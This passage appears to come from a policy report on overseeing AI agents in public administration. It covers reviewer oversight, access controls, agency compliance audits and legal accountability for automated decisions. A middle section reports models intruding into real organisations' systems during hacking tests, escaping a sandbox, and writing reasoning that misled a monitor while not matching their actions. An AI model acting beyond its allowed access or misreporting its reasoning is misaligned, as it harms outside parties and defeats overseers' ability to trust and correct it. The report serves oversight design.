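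Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. In the benefits office, a supervisor could add one false closure a day to the queue and make sure that approving it had no effect. After 50 working days, a catch rate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping, and the test would take only two and a half hours of officials' time. Planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, or officials may learn to spot the tests while still missing real mistakes.

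Regular periods of manual work could keep reviewers' skills from fading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers through unassisted work, and Canada's guide advises having experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand. If each official in the benefits office assessed claims without the agent for one day in ten, the office would need about 11 per cent more reviewing staff. Neither document reports a trial showing how much manual work is enough.

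Workload limits address the time pressure that makes over-reliance more likely. New South Wales limits the number of agents per owner, and the benefits office could limit the number of reviews per official. At three minutes each, 100 reviews fill an official's five hours. Once she reaches that number, the remaining actions should wait for another official or the next day, so that understaffing shows up as a queue. Managers would then have to hire more reviewers, give the agent less work or accept the delay. No trial has shown how many more mistakes people catch under such a limit.

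### Where reviewers have caught mistakes

The best evidence that approval can work in government comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use software that estimates risk to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's permission. Green acknowledges this result but considers it an exception.

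Hotline staff had the details of each report, so they could compare the score with what they already knew. A benefits official could check an agent's proposal the same way if her screen showed the tenant's letters and payslips beside it, but not if the screen showed only a new status and an "approve" button.

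## Whether technical limits hold and agencies apply them

Technical limits are a natural way to back up human approval, because an official who reviews 200 actions a day gets tired, while software that denies an agent access to the payment system works the same way on every attempt. These limits protect claimants only if the agency has installed them and they contain an agent that makes mistakes or falls under an attacker's control.

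### What each limit prevents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the most detailed official advice on these limits. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also published this joint guide, and CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, announced its release on 1 May 2026.

Most of the frameworks covered so far include the same five controls in some form. For the benefits agent, they would work like this:

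| Control | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least-privilege access: the agent can reach only what its task requires | Paying a claimant when the task is to read files | Misuse of access the task does require, such as closing the wrong claim |
| Separate identity: each agent has its own account and keys | Confusion over which agent or official changed a record | Harm by someone who has stolen the agent's keys |
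| Tamper-proof logs: the agent cannot alter the record of its actions | Loss of the evidence | The harmful action itself |
| Rollback: staff can restore an earlier version | Permanent damage to a record | Hardship while a claim was wrongly closed |
| Stop switch: staff can cut the agent off | Further damage once they notice a problem | Damage before they notice |

The guide illustrates least privilege with an agent that handles purchasing. To save time, an organisation gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. Narrower access would reduce the damage, but the agent would still need some access to contracts, so some risk would remain.

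The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend limiting access by time as well as scope. The agent gets credentials for one job, and they expire when the job ends. A central system checks the agent's permission at every request, not just when the agent starts up. The benefits agent could open an applicant's income record while her claim was under assessment, but not after the assessment ended.

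Permissions also need to account for who gives the instruction. In another of the guide's examples, an agent that installs software updates can change files across the whole system. Someone outside the IT team asks it to delete security logs that he could not delete himself, and it does. Checking only the agent's permissions would not reveal the problem, because they allow the deletion.

Separate identities help staff trace an action to an account, but not necessarily to the person behind it. In the purchasing example, the fraudulent payments appear in the log under a trusted agent's name and look routine. The guide recommends keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent not on it.

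The guide recommends that a person review any request to delete a log. Even a log that the agent cannot alter may be incomplete, because the agent's tools may operate outside the monitored system. The guide also warns that logs can be so long and repetitive that staff struggle to find the important entries.

Rollback can mean restoring either the agent or the data, and an office needs both. If a new model misreads payslips for two weeks, returning to the old model prevents new mistakes but leaves the bad recommendations in the files. Restoring the whole database to an earlier date would remove them, along with every correct change staff had made since. The office needs a list of the affected claims so it can correct them individually.

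A stop switch helps less the faster the agent works. If a faulty agent closes ten claims a minute, and staff take 15 minutes to notice and five to stop it, 200 people lose their claims before it stops. A cap of one closure a minute would reduce that to 20. Stopping the agent can also leave work half finished. For example, a letter may have gone out without its deadline being recorded in the applicant's file. The guide recommends designing systems so that some functions can continue safely when others fail.

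The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and they do not claim that these controls are enough. This supports their advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed at all, since eliminating an unnecessary form is safer than having an agent process it.

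### When the real boundary differs from the documented one

A documented limit may not be in place on the network. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber security tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to find secret information on a fictional network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the test environments meant that they did, and neither company knew.

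A government department could make the same mistake. It might state in its risk assessment and in the agent's instructions that the agent has no internet access, while a network setting allows access. The department can check by trying to reach a harmless outside address from the agent's environment. It should repeat the test after every change to the network or the agent's tools.

Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. The company had records of what the models did, but nobody noticed the intrusions in them until the July review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

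Anthropic reported in September that its review had initially missed a set of runs with internet access, including an intrusion from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. A department with an accurate list of its agents' environments and connections would have much less to search after an incident.

Checking settings would not catch every failure. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The settings could have been correct, so only a further layer of protection, such as monitoring outgoing traffic, might have revealed the problem. Internet access can also be deliberate but too broad. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK government test in which a Claude model intentionally given internet access took unauthorised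 actions online.

All of these were tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic ran its own without the safeguards in its public products, so they don't show how often an office agent would enter an outside system. But Anthropic's incidents happened because the two companies understood a network's setup differently, and departments and their suppliers can easily have the same misunderstanding.

Under guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, agencies must test whether AI agents stay within their constraints and access controls, and whether the surrounding systems keep them within limits. The guidance's evaluation criteria call for periodic review but don't set an interval, so an agency could test its agent thoroughly in January and not discover until the following January that a February update had opened a connection.

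### Written reasoning as an explanation

The DTA suggests that agencies save a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and recommends prompting the model to "think step-by-step" so that there is more text to save.

This text is easy to collect, and officials can read it without technical training. If the benefits agent writes that it needs an April payslip and the file contains one, an official can see where the agent went wrong. Anthropic's investigators relied mainly on such text and the models' actions to work out what had happened in the tests.

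In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was a simulation. It revised this account in September and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly during an incident that it was in a simulation. Researchers later reran the model from points partway through the incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully, and it stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation of what it did.

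One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. In tests, monitors that block dangerous behaviour as it happens reliably caught the same behaviour.

Asking the model for an explanation afterwards was no better, because its answers were inconsistent and it was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Anthropic also cites 2026 research by Betley and colleagues, and its own tests of Mythos 5, as evidence that models don't always write down everything that affects their answers.

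An AI agent handling benefits claims might write in its reasoning that a tenant's income was too high, but leave out that it had also given weight to her address. An official who read the text would find a plausible reason and no sign that anything was missing.

A more reliable record would list the documents the agent read, the version of the rules it applied, each tool it used and each result. Agencies have good reason to keep such a record for every consequential decision and to use the agent's written reasoning only as a clue when something goes wrong.

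An office can also test the reason an agent gives by changing the facts. Suppose the agent recommends refusing a tenant's claim and writes that money from her brother put her over the income limit. Staff could rerun the claim in a test system without those payments. If the agent still recommends refusal, its stated reason is incomplete or wrong. Staff would need to repeat the test several times, because the same agent can act differently on identical instructions.

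### What inventories and audits show

Most public evidence about compliance covers whether agencies have disclosed their AI systems, assessed them and made someone responsible for them. Much less is known about whether the controls on those systems work. None of the figures below separates agents from other AI.

The United States publishes the most detail. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. The entries for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether those safeguards exist, though a blank entry does not prove that one is missing.

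After the April 2026 deadline for applying the minimum practices to high-impact AI, reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies and examined their updated inventories. The results varied widely:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
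| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring plans as unfinished and its independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from one use; had not met all the requirements for another |
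| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

The Veterans Affairs update alone may have reduced the share of uses with missing information. The Energy Department's changes are more worrying for the control of agents. The products it relabelled include Copilot Studio, which Microsoft sells as a tool for building agents. Its risk depends on what staff build with it, so a single label for the product is not very informative.

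Waivers were rare. FedScoop identified one in use, for a document search tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. Officials had waived the tool's independent review, but the tool probably did not need a waiver because it was not classed as high-impact.

Agencies have so far removed more systems from the rules by reclassifying them than by granting waivers. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight others had gained it. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

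Agencies decided that a further 110 uses were not high-impact, although the government presumes that uses of their type are. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's policy, argues that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. This test is close to the one in Canada's directive and would probably bring many of the 110 uses back under the rules.

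Some agencies did not produce an inventory at all. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024, though the law required it to. The agency published its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

The number of algorithmic transparency records published in the UK has grown quickly from a low base. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee counted only 33 in January 2025. The total reached 59 that May, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

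By the end of 2025, UK departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, as they had committed to do. The commitment did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had failed to identify. When the minister was asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, he pointed to these records (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*). The records might not include an agent that only sorts internal files.

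Australian agencies have to publish statements about how they use and govern AI. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) examined 110 of these statements six months after the February 2025 deadline. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, and half of those came from bodies that were using AI. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the government's standard without adding useful information. The researchers found no statement for another 30 bodies that might have been required to publish one.

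Weatherall and colleagues also point out that the policy sets no consequences for agencies that fail to comply, and that courts would probably not enforce it. They recommended a central list of statements, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) launched that March. The list makes statements easier to find, but the agency states that it does not validate or endorse them (*Australian Government AI transparency statements*, 2026).

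In 2023–24, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that 56 federal bodies used AI, but only 36 had policies for governing it and 15 had policies for checking that it worked as intended, according to the law firm Mallesons' *AI governance in government*. The ANAO's more recent *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2025–26* covers IT systems in general. IT controls accounted for 71 per cent of its findings, up from 65 per cent a year earlier, although the total number of findings fell.

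Auditors in New South Wales examined ten agencies that use AI more than most. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten keep an AI register but did not consistently record every use. The same audit found that fewer than half of agencies reported meeting requirements to protect their systems and manage cyber risks, according to Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit*. The accounts, networks and databases that control staff access also enforce an AI agent's permissions, so an agency that cannot control its staff's access to an old database will struggle to control an agent's.

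The impact assessments that Canadian departments publish do not test whether an agent's permissions block prohibited actions. An auditor could test this by selecting 20 running agents, checking in a safe environment whether each prohibited action is blocked, and publishing how many limits failed.

### Why one-off approvals fit agents poorly

Inventories and impact assessments describe a system at one point in time. Schmitz and colleagues studied whether this approach could work for AI agents. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed officials at six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal).

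In these agencies, separate units handled data protection, cyber security and accessibility, and some could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at certain points, such as when a project began, used a new type of data, moved to a new stage or gained a new feature. Oversight was generally not continuous after approval. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial, and some teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to the units.

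Approval by a compliance unit can work for software that changes only when someone releases a new version. An agent may choose a new sequence of actions for every case, and its behaviour can change when staff connect another tool or a supplier updates the model. If the unit had to approve each of these events, it would soon have a long queue, but if none needed approval, the original approval would gradually stop matching the agent in use. The purchasing agent in the joint guide had this second problem because its organisation never reviewed its permissions after launch.

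Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents should do much of the daily oversight. A benefits assessor is more likely than a security specialist to notice that an agent has started asking for the wrong payslips. Central teams would still coordinate the work, test agents before launch and audit them. Officials who had worked in such mixed teams reported more successful projects and fewer compliance problems.

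The evidence is thin. The researchers conducted only six interviews and recruited all the participants through an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated. They asked mainly about existing digital projects, so their conclusions about agents are largely predictions. They also acknowledge that the results may not apply outside Germany.

Their proposal also adds work for people who have little time for it. The officials described heavy workloads and limited digital skills outside specialist units, and said staff saw supervising imperfect software as a burden. If a department simply told its benefits assessors to monitor an agent on top of their existing work, they could end up making the same hurried checks that make human approval unreliable.

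Dividing monitoring by expertise would help. Schmitz and colleagues recommend separate tools for technical teams and for officials who know the subject, with the officials' tools using terms from their own work. A central team could automatically test every agent's permissions each night and suspend any agent that failed. Benefits assessors would then need to check only whether the agent was handling claims correctly.

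## Who answers to a citizen when an agent gets it wrong

However carefully a department monitors its agent, some tenants will lose a rent subsidy because of its mistakes. Governments promise "accountability" in such cases, but they use the word for four different things:

| | Who answers to whom | What the tenant may get | Where the rules come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal duty | The agent's owner, to her managers | A repaired agent, which mainly helps later claimants | Agent frameworks and employment rules |
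| Legal liability | The agency, to a court | An order to decide again, or compensation | Administrative, tort and privacy law |
| Reasons and appeal | The agency, to the tenant | An explanation and a new decision | Benefit laws, administrative law and effect-based rules |
| Public answerability | Ministers and agency heads, to parliament, auditors and ombudsmen | An investigation, or a change to the whole scheme | Constitutional, audit and ombudsman laws |

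The agent frameworks in Canada, Singapore, Australia and Japan mostly create internal duties. They also produce evidence, such as logs, that a court or auditor can use. But a citizen cannot enforce a duty that the official responsible for an agent owes to a manager, and the frameworks leave liability, appeals and parliamentary scrutiny to other law. Much of that law was written when officials made every decision.

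### Can an official's power pass to software?

A statute usually gives a power to the holder of an office, such as the head of a department, and lets her delegate it to other officials. She can use software to calculate an award, but permission to delegate to officials does not by itself let her hand the decision to software, which holds no office. If an agent decides without legal authority, a court may find its decisions invalid. That would help applicants whom the agent wrongly refused, but it would also cast doubt on the awards it made correctly.

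Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, advises agencies in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The law must also nominate a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law typically treats the system's decision as that person's own. The nominee is usually a minister or the agency head, or the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity.

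Several statutes already link decisions made by computers to a responsible agency or official. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 lets computer programs make decisions, which count as the agency's. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own.

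These laws are better suited to decisions based on fixed criteria than to those that require judgement. The Australian drafters tell agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they automate a discretionary decision, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts to find work. Parliamentary committees also check whether a system would apply rigid criteria to decisions that the law requires officials to make case by case. Departments want agents largely because they can handle cases that don't fit fixed rules, so the uses that appeal most to departments often have the weakest legal basis.

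### Pintarich and the unread letter

The leading Australian case on what counts as a decision is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official typed details into a template, and software produced a letter that the official did not read before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43, a figure that included estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and it refused to waive most of the interest.

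Pintarich lost by two judges to one. The majority accepted that the natural reading of the letter was in his favour, but held that a decision to waive interest requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The official had not reached any conclusion about the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, warned that an agency could now disown a letter by pointing to what its official privately intended. He wrote that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static" when machines increasingly make decisions. The High Court refused to hear an appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success, as Campbell (2018) explains in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, also argues for a more flexible and modern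 reading of "decision".

The majority thought this kind of mistake was unlikely to happen often. Agents could make it common, because they write letters that no official reads before they are sent. Suppose an agent whose job is to ask for missing payslips instead tells a tenant that the department has approved her claim, and she signs a lease. The department could argue that nobody had approved the claim. A statute that authorises the agent to decide claims would help her, but one that authorises it only for other tasks might not.

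The ruling could also affect a tenant whose claim an agent closes. If no official reached a conclusion, the department might argue that she has no decision to appeal. But that would mean it has never decided her claim, so she could ask a court to order it to decide. The majority also accepted that their test might not suit every context and distinguished cases about what people can appeal against. A court could therefore still treat the closure as a decision, but she shouldn't have to sue to learn whether she can appeal.

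### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had clear authority to use computers, but its calculation was unlawful. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government used income averaging to compare the income that benefit recipients reported with their tax records. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would spread her income over all 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have earned an unreported $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If she didn't explain the difference, the department would decide that she owed it money, which it could take from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

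The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

In late 2014 government lawyers warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it in others.

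The remedies took years. The government agreed to repay the debts, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of about $112 million. A royal commission then published thousands of documents, which gave the claimants grounds to allege misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, claimants must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or recklessly disregarded the likely harm. An honest mistake is not enough, so such a claim would help few people harmed by a faulty agent.

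The government settled before a trial could decide the allegation. The Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement, which provides up to $475 million in compensation, in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered and that the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion. The government had meant to save $1.7 billion through the wider package of measures that included Robodebt.

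People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving loss, or seek more through an individual assessment. The last individual payments are due by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand without knowing why the model had chosen them.

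Officials interpreted the benefits law so strictly that parents who made a small mistake, or could not prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, often had to repay the whole allowance. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and resigned the following month. Almost 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, at a cost of billions of euros. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

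### Would today's rules have stopped them?

Neither scheme used an AI agent, so most of the new agent frameworks would not have covered them. If they had applied, or if the effect-based rules had been in force, the likely results would have been:

| Rule | Robodebt | Dutch scandal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory authority for computer decisions | No: the authority existed | No: officials made the decisions |
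| Approval by an official | Only if the official could reject averaging | No: officials already reviewed the claims |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Perhaps, through expert review and a published assessment | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, once its duties start | Doubtful: a simple calculation may not count as AI | Probably for the use of nationality, but not for the repayment rule |
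| EU and UK limits on automated decisions | Only for people who asked for a review | Doubtful: officials were involved |
| US memo on high-impact AI | No: it excludes systems that only follow written rules | Perhaps, if the model's score was a principal basis for decisions |
| Checks on outcomes | Yes, if auditors compared debts with payslips and managers acted | Yes, if auditors compared results by nationality and managers acted |

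A warning helps only if managers act on it. Australian officials already had legal advice and tribunal rulings against averaging, so another warning might have changed little. A more useful rule would require a department that loses an appeal to check whether other cases contain the same error, and to stop collecting similar debts until it has finished checking. None of the agent frameworks requires this.

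Even that rule would have done little for Dutch parents before 2019, because the courts were upholding the repayments under a harsh reading of the benefits law. AI rules cannot correct such a reading, though they can expose bias in how people are selected for investigation.

### Australia's unfinished reform

In July 2023, the Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, and create or expand a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The government accepted all the recommendations it responded to, some only in principle (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*).

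There is still no such law. A public consultation ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), and in 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill to require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, give people a right to fast review, and ensure that a person can override high-risk decisions. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) cites an algorithm that determined aged-care funding for most of a year, when nobody could override its errors. She says a later fix allows changes only when a result is "clearly incorrect".

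The government is unlikely to support Kate Chaney's bill because it is still working on its own safeguards, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). OPAX's parliamentary tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no progress since she introduced it.

A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty applies even if a person reviews the program's output, as Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*. This closes a gap that EU and UK law leaves open. But a general statement on a website would not tell a tenant that an agent had closed her claim. More usefully,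 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) recommends that laws authorising automated decisions require a notice to each person affected.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) raises an objection to every agent framework that names an owner. She describes how people blame the nearest human operator for failures of automated systems over which the operator had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing situation, but much of the later discussion focused on their errors.

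The official in the Pintarich case should have read the letter, but he had not written the misleading sentence, and he worked with hundreds of templates that other people had designed. The person registered as an agent's owner may likewise have no say over the model or the launch date.

Defenders of named owners reply that unless someone is answerable, a tenant's complaint may never reach anyone who will deal with it. A named official also has a reason to raise problems before launch, since she will have to explain them later.

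Both sides are right, because answering for a mistake and taking the blame for it are separate. The owner can be the person who explains what happened and gets it corrected. Discipline should depend on what she knew and could have changed, and the agency should pay any compensation. Legal responsibility for the decision belongs with someone senior, as in the Australian drafting advice. The Robodebt claimants similarly directed their misfeasance allegations at the department's head and other senior officials, and argued that the government was liable for what those officials did.

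### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that, beyond a certain point, responsibility can't be divided fairly, and they present this as a mathematical theorem. It applies to a "human-agent collective", a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one agent. For example, a drafting agent sends a recommendation to an official, her corrections go to a checking agent, and its results change the next draft.

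The theorem relies on two measures of an agent's autonomy, each from 0 to 1:

- Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve.
- Epistemic autonomy is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's.

Multiplying them gives the agent's compound autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility:

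- Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which she could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in the loop, and n the number of people and agents in the smallest such loop. The paper argues that some outcomes depend only on the loop, and that no member can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ. The members' shares can therefore total at most n(1 − Λ). If this is less than 1, some responsibility is left over, and nobody outside the loop can take it because nobody outside caused the outcome. This happens whenever

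Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The right-hand side is the Accountability Horizon. With one official and two agents, n is 3 and the horizon is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility, so at least 10 per cent is left unassigned. More logs or audits do not help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. An organisation must accept less autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or assign it to people who did not cause the harm or could not foresee it.

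The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a person would want and the agent's own policy, that the loop settles into a stable result, and that foresight and causal influence go together. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated systems, which checks the model's internal consistency but not whether it describes a real agency.

A key step in the proof looks wrong because it treats a supervisor who cannot follow an agent's reasoning as unable to foresee the outcome. If an agent closes 95 per cent of the files it handles, a supervisor who knows nothing about its reasoning can still predict with 95 per cent confidence that it will close a given file.

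Rare errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent wrongly closes one claim in 1,000, and none of the three members can tell in advance which one. Each member could bear at most 0.1 per cent of the responsibility, and all three together at most 0.3 per cent, even if the agent had very little autonomy. The paper avoids this result by assuming that, below the horizon, the members' foresight adds up to at least 100 per cent. Most mistakes in a benefits office are rare, so the office can't use the formula to decide which agents it can safely answer for.

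The law also doesn't limit compensation in this way. An employer can be fully liable for an employee's wrongful act, however much of it each manager could have foreseen. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest shared responsibility as a solution, and cite the rule that lets courts hold several defendants liable for a single harm. At most, then, their theorem would show that blame cannot always be divided among individuals, and a tenant could still claim compensation from the department.

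The paper's discussion of feedback is more useful. If an agent only sends recommendations to an official, there is no feedback loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is. If the agent also adapts to the official's corrections during a case, it becomes harder to tell whose judgement produced the result. An office can avoid this by saving the agent's original recommendation and preventing the agent from adapting until the official has decided.

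### What a citizen needs to contest an agent's action

To challenge the closure of her claim, a tenant needs:

- notice that it has happened, or is about to happen
- reasons that identify the facts and the rule the department relied on
- access to the records behind those reasons
- a reviewer who has the power to change the result and enough time to examine it
- protection from further loss while she waits, such as a pause in debt collection
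- redress, which means the money she should have received and compensation for any serious harm.

The next table covers four of these. A dash means that the framework largely leaves the matter to other law.

| Framework | Notice | Reasons | Review | Redress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's agent guide | Suggested after some mistakes | Logs that could support them | – | Corrections, but no compensation |
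| Singapore's model framework | Information about the agent | – | A contact person, who may lack power to change the result | – |
| Australia's addendum and the New South Wales guide | That an agent is involved (New South Wales) | Records and a general explanation | – | Restoring earlier versions |
| Japan's Gennai standard | – | – | – | – |
| Canada's directive | From impact level II | With refusals, in more detail as impact rises | Instructions on how to challenge | – |
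| EU law | For high-risk uses, from December 2027 | For some high-risk decisions, from December 2027 | For decisions by software alone | Compensation for data protection breaches |
| UK law | For significant decisions by software alone | Information about the decision | On request, for the same decisions | Compensation for data protection breaches |
| US memo | – | – | When appropriate | – |
| "Agentic State" proposal | – | Logged reasoning | For high-risk decisions | A legally responsible person or institution |

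The tenant may still have rights where there is a dash. A benefits law may already let her appeal, and a court may be able to order the department to decide again. But these rights often depend on a refusal letter, and an agent that closes inactive claims may never send one.

Protection for a citizen while she waits for her appeal receives the least attention, although it may matter most to someone with no savings. A successful appeal after six months does not undo an eviction in the second month. If a claim is already being paid, the department could keep paying until a person has reviewed the agent's proposal to stop. Some of that money would go to people who did not qualify, and the department might not recover it.

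Who bears the burden of proof matters just as much. Under Robodebt, people had to produce evidence, sometimes years later, to disprove debts a computer had estimated. An agent could make such claims faster and support each with a persuasive explanation. The department should have to show the payslip or other record that proves the debt before asking anyone to pay.

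## What happens when an agent acts across several agencies

A right of appeal against a department is most useful when that department made the mistake and can correct it. When an agent works across several agencies, one agency may make the mistake while another causes the harm. Governments are likely to want such agents because, as the World Economic Forum notes, processes such as assessing eligibility don't fit neatly within a single ministry.

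Suppose a man called George dies on 3 March, and a clerk at the civil registry enters the date as 3 January. On 10 March the registry's agent takes four steps:

- It notifies the tax office, which works out George's final tax bill.
- It asks the pension agency to stop his pension. The pension is payable until the end of the month of death, so the agency withholds $1,200 for March and asks his widow, Helen, to repay $1,200 for February.
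- It asks the licensing authority to cancel his driving licence.
- It starts a survivor's claim for Helen at the benefits office. She qualifies for $2,500 if the claim arrives within 60 days of the death. It arrives after seven days, but the office's own agent calculates 66 and closes it as late.

Helen is $4,900 worse off. Each of the four agencies applied its rules correctly to the date it received, so an auditor who checked only one of them might find nothing wrong.

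### Authority to share the data

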